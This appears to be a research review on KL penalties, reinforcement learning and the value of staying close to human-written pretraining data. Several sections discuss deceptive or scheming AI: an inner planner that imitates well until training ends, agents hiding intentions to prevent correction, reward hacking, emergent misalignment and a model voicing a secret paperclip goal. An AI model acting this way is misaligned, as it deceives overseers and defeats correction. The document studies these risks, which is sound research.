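Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which here means one that would repeatedly underestimate harm in a coordinated way:

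probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Training measures how far a predictor is from the ideal one, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given distance before training starts. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. They argue that both are small because coordinated errors need many separate mistakes to line up, and nothing in training rewards such errors. But they do not measure R or C for a real system.

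Bengio and colleagues also have no finished algorithm for the rewriting software, only a specification of what it must achieve. They assume that a claim's truth will usually explain why people say it better than rival accounts do, and they say experiments must check this. A model might hold information that it cannot put into sentences, so they do not claim to have solved the problem of getting a model to report all of it. Their guarantee does not cover misuse or errors caused by too little data.

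Scientist AI shares Hubinger's principle that preferences about outcomes should not alter predictions, but disagrees with him about what to predict. If the goal is to estimate the probability that a statement is true, the pretrained distribution over texts is evidence about the world, and there is no reason to keep a tuned model close to it. Hubinger's argument for closeness is strongest when the developer wants to know what people would write, and the text is something people could plausibly write.

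## Whether human writing is worth staying close to

The formula for the target distribution works just as well for a reference model trained on spam, so any special value in staying close must come from what the reference model learned. Defenders of closeness point out that it was trained on human writing. That writing records knowledge, ways of reasoning and how people treat one another, so a model that stays close to it may pick up some ordinary decency. But the same writing also contains lies, mistakes and many villains.

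### What people have never done

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced program would probably not cause human extinction if it learned only to predict what a person would do, and then did it. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let everyone die. A program that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain carefully how the training would go wrong.

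They answer six such explanations. One adapts an argument that Hubinger and others made in 2019 about a different kind of training. A network might come to contain a planning component with its own goal. If this component predicted that training would alter it if the network imitated people badly, it would let the network imitate them well until training ended, and only then pursue its goal.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that a scheming component would need to believe that the world continues after the current prediction and that its own fate depends on what it does now. Imitation doesn't require these beliefs, because training keeps the component only if it improves the next prediction. Their second reply is that some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the scheming component only approves that part's answer. A constant "yes" would work equally well,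 so training should gradually remove the component or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this second reply conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

Another of the six comes from a piece of fiction by Gwern Branwen. An imitator might infer that it is writing the origin story of an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would still be imitating a human author, and since no human author knows how to take over the real world, a plan that works in fiction would fail in reality.

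This answer relies on the author's ignorance rather than on good intentions. Authors do know how to write a threatening email or a command that deletes files, and a model with access to email and a computer can send that email or run that command. So the answer may rule out extinction, but not smaller harms.

The main argument has a similar weakness. Perhaps no person has taken control of humanity because nobody has ever been able to. In that case, history would look the same however many people had wanted to, so it is no evidence of what someone with the ability would do. The other half of the argument, that few people would accept extinction, is about motives and is plausible. But it is a guess about a situation no one has been in, and someone who would not accept extinction might still rule as a tyrant.

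The distinction between ability and motive matters for tuned models because, if an imitator is safe only because it can do no more than people can, it may stop being safe once a developer rewards it for doing more. Cohen and Hutter see much greater danger in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than to resemble people. A tuned language model starts as an imitator and then learns from a reward, so neither judgement clearly applies to it. Cohen's earlier theorem about agents that exploit an imitator's uncertainty suggests that a KL penalty would not be enough to keep the model as safe as the imitator.

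### Imitation as the source of mild behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies AI systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, thinks present models behave mildly because they imitate people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that when today's language models produce an output as part of a skilful plan, it is almost always because people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He says the reinforcement learning agents he expects in future will produce such an output because it serves a plan that past rewards have made attractive.

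Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context, whether or not it has any motive to. People, by contrast, copy others when they want to, and they may avoid doing what someone they despise does. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but this alone doesn't make them want to join it. Kindness in human writing seldom leads up to a betrayal, so the kindness a pretrained model copies from it usually doesn't either.

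Byrnes illustrates how much comes from pretraining with partly invented probabilities that a model will write a correct answer to a hard problem in mathematics:

| Stage | Probability of a correct answer | Improvement, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 47 |
| After tuning on human or AI feedback | 1% | 1 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 1.5 |

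He credits imitation with 99% of the result, though on these figures pretraining's share is about 95%. Counting in factors of ten also overstates pretraining's importance, because the last two stages raise the model's success rate on the problem from one in a thousand attempts to almost one in three, which is the difference most users would notice.

Byrnes's argument about safety depends on how much of a pretrained model's nice behaviour would stay nice in any situation, and how much would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose. Human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't separate these two kinds, so their ratio stays as pretraining on human writing set it. Verifiable rewards, by contrast, select for success by whatever means, and he expects this to favour the treacherous kind.

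The evidence for this last step is thin. Byrnes relies on general arguments and on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. He also notes that developers used faulty training environments where a model could succeed by cheating, and he doesn't know how much fixing those environments would reduce the problem.

If Byrnes is right, human writing supplies something that nobody yet knows how to specify in a reward. That is a substantial reason to stay close to it, but only as a means to an end. Byrnes is looking for a reward that would make kindness attractive to an agent that never imitated anyone, and if he found one, this reason for staying close would no longer apply.

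### When an imitator cannot match its model

An imitator may also fail because it lacks the abilities of the people it copies. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", a program that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The idea is attractive because a copycat should never do anything its user wouldn't do, such as carry out an elaborate scheme to seize power. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, because a machine that surpasses people in many ways may still be unable to match them in others.

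He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot should obviously stack the blocks slowly, but by several natural measures it would imitate the person best by knocking them over every time.

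Suppose a good observer sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was. If the robot always stacks slowly, the observer is right every time. If it always fails, the observer is right 97.5% of the time. The robot that always fails is also closer to the person by KL divergence, at ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, while a robot that ever stacks slowly is infinitely far away because the person never does that.

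The result follows from a general rule. Let p be the person's distribution, and let S be the set of actions that the imitator can perform. For any policy π that uses only those actions,

KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ p conditioned on S) + ln( 1 / p(S) )

The last term is fixed, so the closest imitator follows the person's distribution conditioned on what the imitator can do. The robot can't perform any of the person's quick successes, so only failures remain.

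A reward can correct this if the desired behaviour is merely rare. Suppose the person in the example instead stacks slowly once in a million attempts, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for a finished stack, with a KL penalty for moving away from the person's behaviour.

| β | Chance that the robot stacks the blocks |
|---|---|
| No reward, imitation only | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% |

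With a strong penalty, the robot keeps failing even though the reward is perfect. If the person never stacks slowly, no positive β fixes this.

A language model faces this problem whenever it lacks something that the people who wrote its training text had. Someone who cites a book usually knows its title. A model that hasn't learned the title can still reproduce the form of a citation. Admissions of ignorance are rare in text that cites books, so an invented title imitates that text better than an admission would. *Foom & Doom 2* makes the related observation that a base model's inventions show what it expects text to look like.

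Christiano's robot fails harmlessly, so the example doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, whose imitator is advanced enough to copy people well. But it does cast doubt on how soon a real system would copy people that well. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano warns that AI systems may be able to manipulate their users before they can imitate them.

His most direct remedy for the robot is to maximise a score, such as a rater's judgment of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. This brings back the dangers of maximisation, so he also proposes a compromise in which the person makes the task easier to copy. It takes the form of a game with three players:

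- Hugh, a person, always performs the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, an AI system, tries to make its work look like Hugh's.
- Eva, another AI system, sees the work and guesses which of them produced it.

In Christiano's version for a finished system, Eva receives 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur receives the opposite. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, because Eva could identify him by his speed. Arthur could then imitate him by stacking slowly. Knocking the pile over would no longer help Arthur, since Hugh never does it.

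Arthur does maximise a reward, but only for passing as Hugh and not for finishing the stack, so it has no reason to find a harmful shortcut to a finished stack. Hugh is the only player who tries to bring about a result in the world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, Arthur also has a reason not to cause one, because Hugh wouldn't.

The drawback is that Arthur learns only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. Hugh must also understand what Eva looks for, and Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in skill. To go further, Christiano would use the trained systems as assistants in later rounds, but he is less certain that this would work.

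The compromise keeps a connection to people without giving existing human writing any special role. Hugh demonstrates a particular task for Arthur's benefit, and Arthur copies him. The contractors who wrote sample answers for InstructGPT did something loosely similar, although they did not adjust their answers to what the model could do. Staying close to such examples is valuable because someone chose them well.

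### Whether human data limits ability

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, see human writing mainly as a limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the best human data in mathematics, programming and science is nearly used up, and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. Human ratings are another limit, because an agent can't learn a better strategy from raters who don't recognise that it is better. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

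In one of their thought experiments, an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the action of spirits, while one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that could only imitate the people of its time would repeat their errors, however intelligent it was.

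Their main recent example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program for formal proofs. This is good evidence that human work need not remain the standard after training starts, but weaker evidence against using human work as a starting point, since AlphaProof itself began with human proofs.

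Silver's new company plans to go further and use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor, and its announcement doesn't show that the approach works for general tasks.

A KL penalty doesn't limit a model as strictly as pure imitation does. Suppose a correct proof gets a reward of 1 and β is 0.01. A model that always writes a proof that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model loses only 0.14 to the penalty. If that probability is 10⁻⁵⁰, it loses 1.15, which is more than the reward. The penalty therefore leaves plenty of room for unusual work and excludes only what the reference model would practically never write. Some discoveries may be excluded, but the model would be very unlikely to find them by sampling anyway.

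Silver and Sutton accept that their approach would give people fewer chances to intervene in what an agent does over a long period, and that the agent's reasoning might be harder to interpret if it moved away from human ways of thinking. They suggest that a network could build each reward from measurements relevant to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The reward would then change over time according to the user's satisfaction, so that people could correct a bad reward before it did great harm.

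Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn this way, but he doesn't think the plan would make them safe. An agent could increase the step count by forcing its user to exercise or attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. Developers can correct such behaviour today by switching the agent off and changing the reward. But an agent that can plan well enough to foresee the correction has a reason to hide its intentions or prevent the correction.

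The step-count examples are the weaker part of the reply, since Silver and Sutton included user satisfaction to catch such failures. Byrnes's point about concealment applies to their full proposal, because a capable agent could also control what its user sees. His point is still a prediction about systems that don't yet exist.

Byrnes is also far more confident than this argument alone can justify. He thinks that, without new techniques, an agent of this kind is almost certainly pretending if it seems nice. People also learn from rewards, yet most care about others. He attributes their concern to innate social drives that no one knows how to reproduce in a reward function. Someone who thought that ordinary experience could teach an agent to care would be much less worried.

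Both sides agree that imitation makes a model more like people. Silver and Sutton object to this because it limits the model's ability, while Byrnes values it because it makes the model less ruthless. Their dispute bears on the KL penalty because the penalty applies whether an unlikely output shows ability or ruthlessness, so a model is penalised as much for an unlikely proof as for an equally unlikely lie.

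### Whose writing it is and what it says about AI

A huge corpus of human writing can still be unrepresentative of humanity, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The web pages used to train GPT-2, for example, came from links on Reddit, whose American users were mostly young men. Filters that remove pages containing certain words can also remove what gay and transgender people write about their own lives. These examples describe the corpora of that period, but the argument still applies to anyone who treats staying close to a corpus as respecting what people in general think.

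A corpus also differs from human behaviour. Much of it is fiction, and some is not prose at all. People wrote the fiction, but its characters often behave as few real people would. Cohen and Hutter's imitator copies what people do, while a pretrained model copies documents. This difference matters for the argument about extinction, because characters in the books a model learns from regularly take over the world, which no real person has done.

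Text about AI is a special case because a tuned model usually learns that it is an AI. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model, which Anthropic had tuned to be a helpful assistant, then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the tuning encouraged this goal. The model probably continued the phrase as the kind of AI described in its pretraining text would.

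In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while adding more about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training shrank these differences but did not eliminate them.

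This controlled experiment is much stronger evidence than an anecdote about paperclips, because the corpora differed by design. But it covers models of only one size, far smaller than the leading systems, and it doesn't show that ordinary web text about AI has as large an effect as the added documents.

Changing the corpus can affect much more than a model's picture of AI. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) describes a method that marks passages in the corpus as good or bad and trains a model to predict text given the mark. When prompted with the good mark, the model produced undesirable output up to ten times less often than a model pretrained in the ordinary way. It still learned from the bad passages, so it could keep the knowledge in them.

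Changing the corpus changes the target distribution, because tuning with a KL penalty only multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the rewards and β. If a new corpus divides the reference model's odds of a harmful answer by eight, it also divides the target's odds by eight, whatever β is. Tice and colleagues' scores show a change of about this size if we read them as probabilities, since 45% is odds of 0.82 and 9% is odds of 0.10.

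Suppose that tuning then reduces the odds tenfold for both models. The probabilities become about 7.6% and 1.0%. The gap between them has shrunk from 36 percentage points to less than 7, but one model's odds of going wrong are still eight times the other's. The gap can therefore shrink even if tuning leaves the effect of the corpus fully intact. If the reward doesn't differ between good and bad answers in some situation, the odds there depend only on the corpus.

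Developers therefore choose part of what a penalty keeps the tuned model close to. If they add thousands of synthetic stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data and then keep the tuned model close to the pretrained one, they keep it close to their own stories as well as to human writing. This is sensible if the stories are good, but the developers are no longer deferring to what humanity wrote.

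The synthetic stories also offer a way to test why someone values staying close to the pretrained distribution. A person who welcomes them because they make the model safer values what the corpus contains rather than its human authorship. Someone who thinks human authorship matters for its own sake should see at least some loss in replacing human text, even if the model behaves better as a result. Korbak's original suggestion, that web text is valuable for its knowledge, reasoning and values, gives no reason to regret the change.

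### Tuning as a choice of character

Marks and colleagues cite the effects of AI-related text as evidence for a broader account of tuning. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They don't claim the idea is original. It builds on *Simulators* and *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and they collect newer evidence for it.

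Part of that evidence comes from the surprising effects of training on a narrow task. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have no obvious connection as skills, but someone who secretly puts flaws into another person's code is more likely to be malicious. If the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider bad behaviour doesn't appear, even though the code is essentially the same.

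Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls the wider misbehaviour, which becomes more common when the pattern is strengthened and less common when it is weakened. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and others found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction already exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

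Tuned models also sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another case reported by Marks and colleagues, a Claude model running a small vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have little reason to reward such claims, but the claims are natural if the Assistant is built from human characters.

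If this account is right, a KL penalty gives little protection against the wrong choice of character. Treat the reference model as a mixture of characters, in which character i has weight wᵢ. The mixture gives every text at least wᵢ times the probability that character i gives it, so

KL(character i ‖ reference model) ≤ ln( 1 / wᵢ )

If a villain has a weight of one in a thousand in the reference model's mixture of characters, a model that always plays the villain is at most 6.9 nats from the reference model, no matter how much it writes. This is less than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a 24-token continuation. The penalty keeps a model within the range of characters it learned from its corpus, but that range includes murderers as well as nurses. The training examples and each character's original weight determine which character the model plays, so developers have another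 reason to care about what goes into the corpus.

Some desirable characters may hardly exist in human writing. Marks and colleagues give the example of an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, can cooperate with many copies of itself and doesn't mind having no lasting memory. People seldom write about such traits because few people or fictional characters have needed them. Staying close to existing human writing would be a disadvantage for these traits, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding new examples of them to the training data.

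It is unclear how much of a tuned model's behaviour comes from the characters it simulates. At one extreme, all goal-directed behaviour belongs to those characters, and the network only computes what they would do. At the other, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. Between these extremes, for example, a developer who rewards a model for keeping users engaged might produce a simple mechanism that switches characters until the user seems interested. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

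One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to fit into a simple version of the account. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide whether the model was to solve a harmless problem about dice (heads) or write a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many variations of the test, the tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

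The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, and the model wasn't writing the Assistant's words. Tuning must therefore have changed the model's predictions about other parts of the conversation. If tuning had only selected a character and left the rest of the predictor alone, the model should still have predicted a fair coin.

The internal measurements are also limited because researchers may recognise patterns that a model keeps from pretraining more easily than patterns that tuning creates. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

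How well the account holds may depend on the amount of tuning. The studies that Marks and colleagues cite give conflicting evidence on whether tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. In one, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining data, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Much larger amounts of post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any learned character. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted behaviour as well as before, though they did not measure this. They think it plausible that the account will become much less useful as training grows further.

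## What heavy reinforcement learning did to the case for closeness

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the over-optimisation study with Gao and Schulman, anticipated in the 2022 exchange what many developers would later do. He expected almost any tuning method to work if it raised the reward reasonably well and controlled how much the model changed. He wrote that a developer who tuned PPO well could remove the KL penalty, because PPO already limits how fast the model changes. He was describing the practice of the time, which changed models only a little. If developers optimised much harder, he expected them to face the old problem of balancing exploration against exploiting what already works.

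In PPO, a model writes a batch of responses, and training then adjusts the probability of each token in them. With the usual setting, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token is 1.2 times as probable as it was when the model wrote the batch. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the increases compound. A token with a probability of one in a million could reach one half after 72 batches, since 1.2⁷² is about 500,000.

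PPO limits how much a model changes in each update, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from a fixed starting point. Hilton's remark addresses the argument that training needs the penalty to stay stable, but not the concern about where the model ends up. That concern became more pressing once developers began to optimise verifiable rewards for thousands of steps.

### Recipes with and without the penalty

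*DAPO* (2025), a complete training system published by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty. They explain that human-feedback tuning aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction "is not necessary". This assumes that the movement is desirable, which is reasonable if the final answer can be checked and nobody minds how the model reached it.

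The system brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 50% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics exam, while plain GRPO reached 30%. The team attributes the whole gap to five other changes, so the figures don't measure the effect of removing the penalty.

One of the five changes was meant to keep responses varied. In early runs with standard algorithms, the model's responses to some questions became nearly identical. The team attributed this to the limit on how much a token's probability can rise per batch. A token at 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 was hardly restricted. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the previous probability kept the output more varied, without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

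Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* because it slowed training, used computing power and added a setting to tune. They also updated the model only once per batch. PPO's own limit can have had no effect, because each token's probability had not changed since the model sampled it. A low learning rate must have kept the steps small. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's comparable model, which scored 47.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 83.3% to 84.9%, so training without a penalty had not damaged that knowledge.

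Many others also left out the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes without one. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty in 2026 to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference model. But the survey also describes two recipes, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still brought large gains.

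DeepSeek also kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different fields benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. The final stage of training also covers general requests, for which a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. Such a score is probably easier to fool than a check on a mathematical answer, which would be a reason to keep a stronger penalty for general requests. However, the only reason DeepSeek gives for varying the strength is that it worked.

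In a recipe like DeepSeek's, a penalty may do little to keep the model close to the pretrained distribution. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six fields with large-scale reinforcement learning, then trained a general model on their outputs before the final stage. A penalty measured against the model at the start of that stage would keep it close to what the specialists learned. A developer can let the model move further from the pretrained distribution by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. If every round fully optimises its objective, ten rounds with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.01.

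Some recipes also apply the penalty incorrectly. The simplest estimate of the divergence for a sampled token is ln(π/π_ref). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this works if the developer subtracts it from the reward, but has no effect on average if the developer differentiates it directly as part of the training loss. The average gradient is then

Σ π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The supposed penalty adds only noise.

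GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has a different fault. The estimate is ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is π_ref/π, and minimising it pushes a sampled token's log-probability upward with strength ρ − 1. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the tuned model gives it 0.0001, the push has strength 999, when it should be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate and attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the old one. Some of the evidence against the penalty may therefore result from computing it badly.

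Developers still limit change during training, but Lambert describes a shift toward limiting how far the model drifts from the slightly older copy that wrote the responses. This drift matters most for agents that take many turns, partly because the software that generates text gives slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Its training was stable on tasks of under five turns but grew more unstable beyond ten. Recipes now often ignore tokens or whole responses on which the two copies disagree too much. Like PPO's limit, these rules restrict how fast the model changes but don't limit how far it can end up from the pretrained model.

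### Experiments that change only the penalty

Comparing whole recipes can't show what the penalty does, because the recipes differ in many other ways. A few teams have trained the same model with and without it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test, though its main question is whether training adds new abilities. Kruszewski and colleagues ran another with Lean proofs.

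| Experiment | Effect of a penalty on the trained task | Other effects of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | Lower average score | Responses grew less in length |
| Skywork-OR1, 7-billion-parameter model | Score levelled off early | The model hardly moved from its reference |
| Yue and colleagues, β = 0.001 | Similar success in one attempt | Far fewer problems solved within 128 attempts |
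| TMax | Lower reward | Milder collapse |
| Kruszewski and colleagues, β = 0.1 | Fewer attempts succeeded | More theorems proved at least once |

The penalty did not improve performance on the trained task in any of these experiments. This is evidence for Christiano's side when the reward is a reliable check, and it matches DeepSeek's experience in mathematics.

Two experiments conflict on whether the penalty preserves variety. It preserved rare proofs in one and reduced the number of problems solved over many attempts in the other. The experiments used different tasks, and their values of β differ by a factor of 100. The second used β = 0.001, which makes the target practically the same as with no penalty, so the penalty can only have affected the path of training. This was a single comparison, so the narrower results could be an accident of the run or of how the team computed the penalty.

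None of these comparisons reports whether a penalty kept the model's reasoning readable or made the model less likely to cheat. Defenders of closeness would most want to know about those effects.

### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained without a penalty may still end up near its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning favours nearby solutions because the model learns from its own samples, which are texts it was already fairly likely to write.

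The team trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers, and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings so that it could compare those that had learned the new task equally well. It then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

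The models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all their earlier skills. The supervised models lost more of theirs as they improved on the new task, and when that task was mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss of other skills.

To find out why, the team built a simpler version of the problem. It trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on just one task, telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far its parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

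These figures are for KL(starting model ‖ tuned model), which reverses the order of the arguments in the usual penalty. The usual order did nearly as well in the small network, at 93%.

A correlation like this could arise without divergence causing the forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the divergence deliberately. For the digit task, they worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A supervised method can therefore protect old skills as well as reinforcement learning does if it aims for a solution close to the original model. A comparison of four algorithms on the chemistry task also showed that the important factor was learning from the model's own samples, and that penalising wrong answers made little difference.

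Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model among those that always succeed. If the network can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting model conditioned on success, which is also the limit of the penalised target as β goes to zero. Training would then reach that policy even without the penalty.

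The proof alternates two ideal steps, which reweight the model's outputs toward success and then fit the model to the result as closely as possible. Real training takes small gradient steps and may behave differently. In the earlier question, the model gives a common correct answer with probability 0.30 and a rare correct answer with probability 0.003. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each answer, with all wrong answers treated as one. If it follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, the odds of the common answer over the rare one rise from 100:1 to about 1,500:1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. This happens because each correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so the common answer's score rises faster.

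This loss adds little to the divergence. Shifting the odds among correct answers from 100:1 to 1,500:1 adds less than 0.01 nats. A model can stay close to its starting point by this measure and keep most of its old skills while losing nearly all of its rare solutions.

*RL's Razor* supports staying close to the starting model as a way to avoid damaging existing skills. Its language experiments started from an instruction-tuned model, so they don't support a special role for the base model or human writing. Shenfeld and colleagues used moderately sized models and say they don't know why a large divergence on one task should disrupt others.

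### New solutions or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning stays near its starting point, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy, but when k is large, it shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

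Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 1%. After tuning, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Tuned model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts because it can still solve the second problem.

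To estimate pass@k for a problem, the team draws n samples, counts the number c that are correct, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that k samples chosen at random are all wrong. If 2 of 256 samples are correct, for example, the estimate for 128 attempts is 75%.

Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed in the same way for mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In their most controlled experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 other problems.

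| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Tuning nearly tripled accuracy but reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once by about 43. On AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the tuned model solved one that its starting model did not, and missed four that the starting model solved.

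A model that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the right answer, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, after removing some that were easy to guess. The base model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, so luck doesn't explain most of its successes. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

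The narrowing did not occur with every algorithm. In a comparison of six, three slightly increased the share of test problems the model could solve at all, the best by less than one percentage point. GRPO's figures in this comparison are those given above for step 150, and most of its loss came after that step.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, and that its abilities remain bounded by those of the base model. The second claim is too strong for the evidence, because the experiment gave the model little chance to discover solutions that the base model couldn't already find in the test. Each training step used 128 problems, with 8 attempts at each. If every step drew one such batch, the model made about 230 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems over 450 steps. A problem that the base model couldn't solve in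 256 attempts would usually have earned no reward in training either, so the model could have learned nothing from it directly.

Other recipes have a similar limitation by design. *DAPO* discards questions when the model's attempts in a batch are all correct or all incorrect. Hu and colleagues removed problems that a model never solved, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept synthetic agent tasks only if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This saves computation but concentrates training on tasks that the model can already solve at least some of the time.

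The main obstacle to new solutions is finding them, which is the exploration problem that Hilton expected. Once a model has found a rare solution, a KL penalty with a small β does little to discourage its use, as the earlier example of a one-in-a-million proof showed.

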